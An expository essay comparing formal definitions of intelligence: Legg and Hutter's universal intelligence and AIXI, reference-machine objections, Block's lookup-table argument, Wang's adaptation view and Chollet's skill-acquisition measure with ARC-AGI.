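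To apply this to environments, Legg and Hutter number all the computable ones and define each environment's complexity as the complexity of its number. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment of complexity 3 has weight 1/8 and one of complexity 10 has weight 1/1,024. They choose a type of reference machine on which no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

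### How different agents score

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but Legg and Hutter argue informally about how several agents would compare. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit even the simplest regularity, although it does well in environments that reward every action. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low. It gets high rewards in the chess environment, but that environment is fairly complex and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in others. Legg and Hutter don't say whether it scores above or below the random agent.

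They rank a very basic learner above both. For each observation, it records how much reward has followed each action. Nine times out of ten, it chooses the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise acts at random. Many environments, including very simple ones, have some structure that this method can exploit.

The basic learner misses other simple patterns. In one environment, the agent always receives the same observation and earns a reward whenever it switches from its previous action. The best policy is to alternate between the two actions, but the basic learner doesn't connect its present action with its previous one. A learner that keeps statistics on the last two turns can discover the pattern, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

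This second learner also has a weakness, which is that it considers only the next reward. Suppose an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting earns a small reward, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down on the following turn earns 16 times as much as resting on that turn. All rewards halve with each turn, which keeps their sum below 1. Over two turns, climbing and then sliding earns about five times as much as resting twice. An agent that maximises only the next reward will stay at the bottom unless it climbs by chance. An agent that maximises the sum of the next two rewards it expects will climb, and Legg and Hutter rank it above the second learner.

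The same reasoning distinguishes the systems in the heated room. The doorstop succeeds only where doing one thing forever is enough. The thermostat is a specialist like Deep Blue, but its specialty is much simpler and therefore has more weight. If we weight the room with normal wiring and the room with swapped wiring equally, the thermostat gets about half the available reward. The learner gets nearly all of it, losing some only while it finds out how the wires are connected. A planner whose stored facts describe the normal wiring will fail in the swapped room, however well it plans, unless it can correct those facts.

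Legg and Hutter are unsure how humans would score on this measure. People should find the patterns in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. Legg and Hutter suggest that some machine learning algorithms might not be far behind us.

### AIXI, the highest-scoring agent

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It starts by assigning every computable environment μ a probability of being the one it is in, which depends on the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation and reward, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted them well and lowers that of the others. It then considers every possible future, weighted by its probability, and chooses the action with the greatest expected total reward. In the heated room, it would initially consider both kinds of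 wiring possible. Once it had sent "on" and seen the temperature fall, it would plan mostly on the assumption that the wires were swapped. No computer can run AIXI, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. Even if it weren't, calculating the expected rewards accurately would take far too long.

AIXI ranks first under Υ, but this isn't independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents. Hutter had constructed that ranking to match AIXI's equations.

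### Three environments and two reference machines

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.8 in all three.

| | Complexity 3 | Complexity 5 | Complexity 10 | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.125 | 0.03125 | 0.00098 | |
| Specialist's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1250 |
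| Generalist's reward | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1258 |

The generalist leads by less than 0.001, and this entire lead comes from what it earns in the most complex environment.

Suppose we use another reference machine, on which the shortest program for the first environment is one bit shorter. The complexity of this environment falls to 2, and its weight rises to 0.25. The specialist now scores 0.250 and the generalist 0.226. Both agents behave as before, but the specialist now counts as more intelligent than the generalist, reversing their earlier ranking.

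The relative intelligence of agents under Υ can depend on the choice of reference machine, as Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so an object's complexity on two machines differs by at most the length of the longer translation program. For many purposes this difference is negligible, as when a string has a complexity of a million bits and the difference is a hundred. But Υ uses complexity as an exponent, so a hundred-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, and in the example a single bit changed the ranking.

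Hibbard (2009), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that Legg and Hutter's measure is unbiased only if the choice of reference universal machine is restricted. He also adapted the measure to finite state machines, which have a limited number of internal states, and proved a "no free lunch" result for this version. Such results show that no method is better than any other on average over all problems of some class. For example, suppose one environment rewards only action 0 and another rewards only action 1. If they have equal weight and the agent can act only once, every policy scores one half. In an earlier version, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), Hibbard used his result to motivate a less abstract measure.

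Legg and Hutter had already answered a similar objection by pointing out that the standard no-free-lunch theorem assumes all problems have equal weight, whereas Υ gives them unequal weights. This is a good answer to the claim that no agent can be more intelligent than another, but it makes the choice of weights even more important. If agents differ in score only because some environments count more than others, whoever chooses the reference machine strongly influences the ranking.

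### How bad a reference machine can be

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how much influence this is. They discount rewards and allow a slightly larger class of environments, including ones that may stop sending observations, but otherwise use the same measure. They prove three results that hold for any ε greater than 0, however small:

- For any reference machine, there is a second machine such that an AIXI that takes its weights from the second scores within ε of the lowest possible score on the first.
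- For any AIXI, there is a reference machine on which it scores at most ε, even though the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which its score is within ε of the best possible.

The third result applies even to an agent that does nothing, which can receive a nearly maximal intelligence score with a suitable reference machine.

The second result has a simple proof. Whatever AIXI does first, some environment gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and a reward of 1 forever after any other first action. A machine can give this environment almost all of the weight.

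For the other two, Leike and Hutter use what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as leaving the heater off, they construct an environment that behaves like an ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. AIXI initially believes that it is in this environment with probability 1/(1 + ε) and in the ordinary mixture with probability ε/(1 + ε). While it follows the policy, both predict the same observations, so it never gets any evidence about which one it is in. If ε is 0.01, AIXI expects a reward of at most 0.0099 from deviating, so it will leave the heater off as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

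AIXI can do worse than chance if it has a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter consider a task with a reward of 1 for each bit the agent predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. The prior can make AIXI stick to a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, while random guessing gets half right on average.

If only a fixed number of turns m count towards the agent's score, there is even a machine on which all policies score the same. When there are two possible actions, this machine reads the first m bits of each program as a list of the turns on which to swap the actions. All possible lists are equally likely, so nothing the agent does affects its expected reward. It is as if the electrician tossed a coin before each reading to decide whether to swap the thermostat's wires. Remembering earlier readings would not help the agent, as it could if the wires had been swapped only once.

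Without weights, comparing agents across all computable environments can't rank one above another. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too, if we consider all computable environments. If two policies differ, at some point they choose different actions after the same history. Some environment from then on gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes the first policy's choice and 0 forever if it makes any other, so the second policy can't do at least as well as the first in every environment.

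### Natural machines and smaller classes of environments

The most common reply is that a sensible person wouldn't use these machines. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the reference machine's complexity. They expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they report that their ranking of simple agents wasn't particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. For example, the one that makes all policies equal has no programs of m bits or fewer.

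A natural machine is hard to define exactly. One proposal is to require short translation programs between the candidate machine and some ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate upper bounds on the lengths of these programs for their dogmatic machine. Running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes at most 7 extra bits if ε is 0.01. The other direction takes at most about as many bits as it takes to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε. The requirement could therefore exclude a machine that is dogmatic about a complicated policy, but it might well admit one that is dogmatic about leaving the heater off. It also leaves open which ordinary machine to start from. According to Leike and Hutter, Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by giving each machine a probability based on how easily other machines can simulate it, but no stable set of probabilities exists.

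Legg and Veness consider choosing the machine for its resemblance to the world. A machine that works like the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one that works like Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. A more complex machine could have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, so the most likely environments would resemble the problems agents face. This would make the score more useful for predicting success in our world but weaken the claim that the measure is universal.

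Legg and Hutter suggest letting agents practise on sample environments before the test. They expect very powerful agents such as AIXI to score highly on any reference machine after enough practice. Leike and Hutter's theorems don't contradict this, because they concern agents that start without any experience.

Another reply is to restrict the class of environments. The threat of hell works only because some mistakes are irreversible. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the agent can always get back to any state it has left. Leike and Hutter note that if all environments are of this kind and the agent's planning horizon grows without limit, an agent like AIXI eventually performs as well as possible. However, the restriction excludes many situations in which intelligence matters, such as those where a robot could drive off a cliff. Eventual success also doesn't guarantee a high score, because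 early rewards count too.

Leike and Hutter blame the problem on a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start earning rewards early, so it may never test the assumptions in its initial weights. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores more, and its average performance approaches the optimum whatever the reference machine. To do so, it has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Υ is also relative, so a claim that one agent is more intelligent than another is incomplete unless it specifies the reference machine. Rankings that hold on many simple machines deserve more confidence than those that depend on one.

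### Estimating a score that nobody can calculate

Another objection is that nobody can calculate Υ, since it depends on Kolmogorov complexity and a sum over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter reply that they offer a definition of intelligence, not a test for it, and compare it with the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it contains no significant regularity. We can't check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. If we defined randomness as passing these tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They think we should improve the tests and keep the definition.

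Legg and Veness built such a test, which they call the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They don't calculate the complexity of any environment, which would be very expensive. An earlier test based on sequence puzzles had to run over two trillion programs to determine the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. Instead, they generate random programs, run each as an environment and average the agent's rewards:

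$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{V}(\pi,p_i)$$

N is the number of programs, p_i is one of them, and V̂ is the total reward the agent earns in a single trial. Explicit weights are unnecessary because randomly chosen bits produce a given program of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs come up more often. This differs slightly from the original definition because every program that produces an environment contributes to that environment's weight, not just the shortest.

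The programs are in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random value. On each turn, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes two symbols, first a reward between −100 and 100 and then an observation. They discard programs that take more than 1,000 steps to respond. They run each remaining program twice, once with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. They also use trials of fixed length instead of a bound on total reward, because there is no practical way to know whether a program's rewards will stay within the bound.

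They tested six agents. One acted at random. Another, Freq, recorded the average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward for each action in each situation. The sixth, MC-AIXI, is an approximation of AIXI that learns to predict its environment and plans by simulating possible futures. Each test used 10,000 sample programs, except for tests of MC-AIXI, which is much slower to run.

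In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents scored in the order that Legg and Veness expected. From lowest to highest, they were the random agent, Freq, the three Q-learning agents from simplest to most refined, and MC-AIXI. Scores were lower in shorter trials, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it took longer to learn. The other agents kept their order. MC-AIXI scored higher when it simulated more possible futures. It also scored higher when it used more of its history to make predictions, but apparently only up to a depth of eight.

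Legg and Veness also varied the reference machine. They changed the number of symbols, had the program write the observation before the reward, and gave it more time per turn. The results were qualitatively the same. This is some evidence that natural machines give sensible rankings, but all of these machines were minor variations of one simple language, and Legg and Veness call the evidence a single data point. BF was the first machine they tried, so they didn't search for one that produced the ranking they wanted, which is somewhat reassuring.

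The test also gives an idea of what the simplest environments are like. Almost 40 per cent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting. Once programs reached 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them. Humans might not do well in such a test. In a related experiment by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, people did no better than simple Q-learning in small environments with random transitions. Legg and Veness suspect that such patterns suit algorithms better than people.

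### Rewards and computing costs

Υ counts an agent as successful only if it collects reward, which is a problem when the agent wants something else. *On the universal definition of intelligence* gives the example of a person and an AI system playing a puzzle game. The designers built the system to get a high score, but the person may care more about enjoying the game, so comparing their scores would underestimate the person's intelligence. Psychologists who test animals reduce this problem by offering food that the animals want, but Υ has no equivalent. Υ scores a policy, so an agent that could earn a reward but doesn't try gets the same result as one that can't.

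Rewards also make failure harder to interpret, because an agent has to work out what the task is from its rewards before it can solve it. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that such tests, like tests of animals, mix these two abilities. They accept this because they want to include agents that don't understand instructions.

A further objection is that a reward is a single number, while people have several needs that can't replace each other, such as food and sleep. A tester could combine these into one number, but would have to decide how much food makes up for an hour of lost sleep. Υ includes every computable way of combining them, each as part of a different environment, and the reference machine determines the weight of each.

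Υ also doesn't account for how much computing an agent does. Several definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection include limited resources. Ray Kurzweil's, for example, describes intelligence as the ability to use limited resources optimally to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter think including them is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real agent has limited resources anyway, the definition doesn't need to mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Legg and Hutter consider efficiency important, but as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation.

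The rat example is convincing as long as the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. This is always true under Υ, because the agent and the environment take turns. A real robot that takes too long to plan how to avoid a falling rock will be hit before it can move. Thinking always takes time for an embedded agent, because its computation takes place inside the environment.

### A comparison from 2026

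*On the universal definition of intelligence* (January 2026) compares six kinds of definition using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good definition should be similar to the ordinary concept, exact, fruitful for science and simple. The paper discusses Legg and Hutter's definition with others that define intelligence as adaptation to an environment. It rates this approach very highly for simplicity and considers it one of the most widely accepted among experts, but finds it too broad, unable to account for planning, and hard to test.

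To show that the approach is too broad, the paper gives examples of organisms that adapt well but that people usually consider to have little or no intelligence. Some viruses infect several species, and tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure. These examples are a better objection to the word "adaptation" than to the formula, because tardigrades survive freezing thanks to how their bodies are built, while Υ counts only the rewards an agent earns through its choice of actions. The paper's example of jumping spiders is harder to dismiss, since they choose their movements to suit their prey. But with a measure of degree, the spider can get a low score without anyone having to decide whether it is intelligent.

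The objection about planning is that adaptation concerns an agent's response to its present environment, not its ability to anticipate the future. The paper similarly argues that definitions based on reward favour greedy agents, which take what they can at every stage, and it uses the experiment in which children can have more marshmallows if they wait. This argument doesn't apply to Υ, which adds up the rewards over the agent's whole future. The child who waits, like the agent that climbs the slide, therefore scores higher than an impatient rival.

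The third criticism is that no test can cover every environment, so any choice of test environments introduces bias. Legg and Veness's method partly answers this by sampling environments at random, which gives an estimate with a known margin of error. However, the choice of reference machine determines how much weight each environment gets in the sample, so the remaining bias is the one identified by Hibbard and by Leike and Hutter.

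The paper itself defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. One reason it gives is that adaptation results from intelligence but doesn't explain it. Birds, for example, migrate successfully, but partly by instinct. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out such explanations. How an agent works internally doesn't matter to them, and they would count even an impossibly large lookup table as intelligent if it performed well enough.

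## Lookup tables and learners: whether intelligence is skill or its acquisition

Legg and Hutter's conclusion about lookup tables follows from any purely behavioural definition of intelligence, because a large enough table can have the same policy as any other system. The philosopher Ned Block thought this conclusion was absurd and used it to argue that intelligence can't depend on behaviour alone.

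### Block's conversation machine

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block sees two weaknesses in the test. The first is that judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. The second is that an intelligent system might fail because it is paralysed or would rather seem stupid. Block therefore drops the judge's verdict and considers a better definition, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

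His argument against this definition has five steps:

1. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite.
2. A large team of programmers could in principle list every such conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might use the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
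3. A simple machine could store the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.
4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so it is intelligent according to the definition.
5. Once we know how the machine works, we can see that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

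Block concludes that the definition is false, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He claims only that at least one kind of processing, searching a list of ready-made replies, isn't enough. He doesn't claim that intelligent systems must work as humans do. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their brains processed information differently. He also extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. An intelligent being could have senses with limited resolution, and so a finite number of possible experiences in a given time, which programmers could in principle list too.

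The fifth step is the controversial one, since someone committed to the definition could deny it. Block supports the step with a story he heard was true. A man plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. We stop being impressed when we learn how he did it, which suggests that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances.

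### The size of the table

An obvious reply is that nobody could build this machine. Suppose a system receives one of 10 possible inputs at each of 50 steps, and a table stores an action for every history of inputs. The table needs 10 entries for the first step, 100 for the second and 10^50 for the last. The total is about 1.1 × 10^50, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth, and each further step multiplies it by about ten.

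Conversations need far larger tables. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. He notes that the machine could save space by storing a tree with just one reply to each thing the other person might say. Only that person's 50 sentences would then create new branches, but there would still be 10^750 of them.

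Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. The definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so a single conceivable exception refutes it, even if the exception would break the laws of physics. He adds that a smaller machine might match real people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble. It could combine a limited number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. But he admits that these shortcuts only postpone the explosion in size.

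Another objection is that the programmers have to know how long the test will last. A definition of intelligence could require the capacity to continue a conversation of any length, which no finite table has. Block replies that people don't have it either, because they die. We could say that people would have it if they lived forever and had unlimited memory, but that would describe their mental mechanisms, which a behavioural definition was supposed to avoid.

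Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that a system must reply sensibly without letting its search grow exponentially. Block thinks Dennett concedes his point by doing so, because the amendment is about what happens inside the system. He also finds the amendment ambiguous, since some version of his machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough, but humans might not qualify if it has to avoid that growth altogether.

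Block is right that the amendment gives up a purely behavioural definition, though it restricts only the amount of processing, not the kind. The size of the table also matters more in practice than in his argument, because no real machine could store replies to every possible conversation lasting several hours. If a machine replies sensibly for that long whatever people say to it, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence for the right kind of processing, even if intelligence does not consist of behaviour.

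### The programmers' intelligence

Block attributes the intelligence in the machine's impressive replies to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. One could object that this reasoning would rule out all machine intelligence, since every artificial system owes its abilities to its designers. Block answers that if designers built in general methods of learning and problem solving, the intelligence the machine displayed would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents contributed to it.

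However, Block's case doesn't depend on the programmers. He says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. In his view, it is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. He admits he can't say exactly what richer processing would consist of, but he doesn't think he needs to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

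Some philosophers agree that the machine lacks intelligence but attribute this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing, because others decided in advance everything it says. An observer could not learn this from the conversation, so the reply works only if "behaviour" includes where the words came from.

### Judging a system from outside

Other researchers want to exclude internal processing from the definition. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, compare the problem to black-box testing in engineering, where the tester supplies inputs and checks the outputs without seeing how the product works. They argue that such a definition can apply to any system and prevents people from dismissing a machine merely because it doesn't think the way humans do.

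They nevertheless accept that a lookup table can choose the best output every time without any other intelligence. They conclude that intelligence involves learning, knowledge and reasoning as well as skill at a task. Their formula adds how well a system's internal model matches the world, how close its chosen actions come to its goal and how quickly it chooses them, and how much all of this improves with experience.

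The first of these terms is a problem for a definition meant to depend only on inputs and outputs, because two systems could behave identically but have different internal models, or one might have no model at all. Sritriratanarak and Garcia acknowledge that they haven't described how to measure the terms. They include speed because a system with unlimited time could find the best plan by brute force. The speed term penalizes slow search, but a lookup table whose designers did all the work beforehand could still answer quickly.

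One could defend the behavioural view more consistently by accepting that the table is intelligent. Universal intelligence has this result because it measures how much an agent achieves. Block asks whether a system has thought or reason at all, so his argument doesn't show that such a measure is mistaken, only that a high score wouldn't settle his question. Requiring an internal model wouldn't help either, because a theorem shows that even a lookup table can encode a model of its environment.

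### Wang: adapting with too little knowledge and time

If the trouble with the table is that it starts with all its answers, a definition could require a system to gain abilities it didn't start with. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang gives a definition he first published in 1995, which calls a system intelligent if it processes information and can "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

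Knowledge is insufficient when the system doesn't already know a procedure that solves the problem perfectly. Resources are insufficient when it can't afford to carry out the procedure, usually for lack of time. Wang requires an intelligent system to work under three conditions:

- The system is finite, so its speed and memory are limited.
- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late.
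- It is open to tasks of any content, including ones beyond its present skills, and to evidence that conflicts with its beliefs.

Wang points out that this is stricter than having limited resources. A system with limited resources could accept only the tasks it can already handle, but an open system can't.

Adaptation, for Wang, means that the system draws on its past experience to predict the future and to decide how to use its limited resources. The system has to do this within its own lifetime, so evolution doesn't count. Wang still counts a sensible adjustment as adaptive if it makes things worse because the future turns out differently from the past.

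On this definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which Wang calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. A system with a fixed ability has no intelligence, however well it performs. The doorstop, the thermostat, a table of stored replies and a planner that can't revise its facts are all systems of this kind. The learner has some intelligence if it also meets the three conditions, which a learner designed for one heater may not. By the same reasoning, a neural network whose developers have stopped training it would have no intelligence, except to the extent that it can still adapt to its input while running.

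Wang thinks intelligence is worth having in environments that change, but not too fast or too radically. If nobody ever touches the wiring in the heated room, a thermostat works as well as a learner and is simpler. The learner has the advantage if the electrician swaps the wires once a month. But if the electrician tosses a coin before every reading to decide how to connect them, neither system can do anything useful.

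One objection to Wang's condition of insufficient knowledge and resources is that a system that solves a problem must have had enough of both. Wang replies that they were insufficient when the system began, and that the condition applies to its situation as a whole. An intelligent system can have some easy tasks, as long as it doesn't depend on having a ready procedure for everything.

A more difficult objection is that every computer runs fixed algorithms, including Wang's own reasoning system, NARS. Wang answers that only the individual steps of NARS are fixed. The system combines them according to its experience and the time available, so it may handle the same problem differently the next time. But if we define the policy of NARS over whole histories, it never changes, and the same is true of the learner's. We can distinguish fixed from adaptive systems only by comparing how a system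 handles a kind of problem at different times. This comparison is reasonable, but Wang's definition needs to include it.

The definition also oddly implies that a system could become too capable to be intelligent. A being that knew the best procedure for every possible problem and always had time to carry it out would have no need to adapt, so Wang would have to deny that it was intelligent. Legg and Hutter's objection to resource limits applies here, since they see no reason to call a system less intelligent because it has more computing power. Wang replies that tests of intelligence have time limits, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best.

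Wang's definition is also hard to turn into a score. He thinks one system can be more intelligent than another by learning from more kinds of information or adapting more efficiently. But he doubts that a fixed set of problems can measure this, because designers can prepare a computer for any particular set. He offers his definition as a working one that gives researchers a goal, and he doesn't call rival definitions wrong.

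### Chollet: how efficiently a system gains skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) tries to account for what designers can prepare in advance. He argues that developers can produce as much skill as they like at a known task by programming in the answers or supplying more training data. His example is a table that stores situations with suitable actions and handles each new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough examples, it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data, although it hardly generalises.

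OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, though only in a restricted version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found strategies that reliably defeated it. Chollet thinks we overestimate such programs because we judge them as we would judge people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, but a program may play well without one.

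He therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it gains skill over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise. The definition has to specify the range because he doesn't think intelligence can be universal. For instance, people are good at finding short routes between points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible methods when asked for the longest route.

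#### The formula

In Chollet's setup, a system trains on a task and produces a program for it, which he calls a skill program. The skill program then faces new situations alone. He compares it to the ink and paper of a written proof, because the intelligence lies in the process that produced it. With slightly simplified notation, the system's intelligence is

$$I=\underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_C p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

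Avg is the average over all tasks T in the chosen range. θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω_T is the value we place on reaching it. C is a possible course of training, and p_C is its probability. The sum includes only training that leads to a solution, so a system that sometimes fails to learn gets a lower score.

The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, and K(S) its length in bits. K(S | X) is the number of bits still needed to produce S if we already have X. A_0 is the system before training, A_t is the system at step t of training, and d_t is the information it receives at that step.

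P stands for priors, the share of the solution that was already in the system before training:

$$P=\frac{K(S)-K(S\mid A_0)}{K(S)}$$

Only relevant knowledge counts. Storing a large encyclopedia hardly lowers a system's score on a task that the encyclopedia doesn't help with.

E is experience, the relevant and new information that the system receives:

$$E=\frac{1}{K(S)}\sum_t\left[K(S\mid A_t)-K(S\mid A_t,d_t)\right]$$

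A training step adds nothing to E if the system has already learned what that step could teach it. If the system has to see something twice, the part it missed the first time counts again.

GD is generalisation difficulty. Let S_train be the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. Then

$$GD=\frac{K(S\mid S_{train},A_0)}{K(S)}$$

This is the share of the solution that we would still have to supply if we had both S_train and the untrained system. It is high when doing well in new situations takes much more than doing well in training. Chollet illustrates this with three labelled points on a line. A system sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, then has to label −0.1, which is true. The short rule "true if greater than zero" fits both training points but labels −0.1 false. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one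 gets it right.

#### Equal skill, unequal experience

Suppose two learners must learn to control the heated room, and the shortest solution is 100 bits long. Each starts with 20 of these bits, so P is 0.2. Let GD be 0.5 for both. The fast learner takes ten readings and absorbs all 8 relevant bits from each, so its E is 0.8 and its score is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

The slow learner absorbs only half of each reading and has to see it again for the rest. Each reading counts as 8 bits the first time and 4 the second, for a total of 120 bits over twenty readings. Its E is 1.2, and its score is 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36. Both learners now control the room equally well, so they would get the same result on a test of skill.

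We can add two systems that control the room just as well but had more built in. To keep the numbers simple, the table assumes that the task's value and skill level are both 1 and that each system always solves it.

| System | Priors P | Experience E | Generalisation difficulty GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Learner with more built in | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
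| Table with all the answers | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third system absorbs everything it sees, as the fast learner does, so its priors and experience also add up to 1. It scores lower because its built-in knowledge left less to generalise. The table scores zero because it contained the whole solution from the start, whether programmers or a cosmic accident put it there.

#### Objections to the formula

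Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the shortest solution is incomputable in general. The score also depends on the reference machine, though probably less than universal intelligence does, since Chollet uses complexity in ratios instead of as an exponent. The choice of machine matters most for tasks with short solutions. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's paper, is sceptical that generalisation can be measured at all and suggests that maximising generalisation would probably lead to something trivial.

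Chollet assigns a task a generalisation difficulty of zero if the simplest program that fits the training examples keeps working afterwards. Suppose the examples are 2, 4, 6, 8, and the shortest program that fits them is "double the position". If the next number is 10, continuing the sequence requires no generalisation by Chollet's formula, so a system gets no credit for it. Even a scientist who discovered the simplest law that fitted the data would get no credit if the law turned out to be correct. Finding the simplest program can be extremely hard, but Chollet's measure includes only the missing information, not the work of finding the program. By contrast, agents score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure if they prefer simple explanations.

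Block's argument can also be made with a table that stores what the fast learner would do after every possible history, rather than the solution to any task. If someone swaps the wires, the table reverses its signals after the same readings as the learner. A short program could generate the whole table by running the learner on every history, so the table contains hardly any more information about the task than the learner does. Its priors are therefore higher by at most the few bits needed for the copying, and generalisation is just as difficult. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure the table's physical size or the time needed to fill it, so the table should score about as high as the learner.

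Chollet's formula excludes a table of answers but not a table that copies a learner. Anyone who thinks the second table is also unintelligent needs a further condition, such as a limit on memory and computation. Wang's requirement that the system be finite would rule out this table in practice, because the table would have to be enormous. Chollet mentions efficient use of computation, time and energy as possible additions to his definition but leaves them out of the formula. He hopes the formula will help researchers build more flexible systems, and doesn't present it as the one true definition.

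### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

Chollet proposed a practical test in the same paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. In the original version, each task shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only knowledge of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry, which humans have from birth according to one theory in developmental psychology. They shouldn't require language or other learned knowledge, such as what an arrow means.

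The test puts part of the definition into practice. Its tasks are new to the system, so a table of answers to known tasks won't help, and the system gets little experience of each task because it sees only a few examples. But the score mostly measures success. Nobody divides it by P + E, because nobody can calculate these terms, and the test doesn't show how much relevant knowledge a system started with.

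Chollet tried to solve this by fixing what the test-taker should know. Systems with fewer priors than the test assumes would be at a disadvantage, and systems with more shouldn't take it. Applied strictly, his rule would exclude language models, because their training gives them much knowledge that people have to learn. Developers can also prepare specifically for the test. *Continual-ARC* (2026), which proposes a longer test based on ARC, uses programs that can generate new examples of any training task in the first edition. Such programs are useful to researchers, but they also provide the unlimited training data that Chollet warned about.

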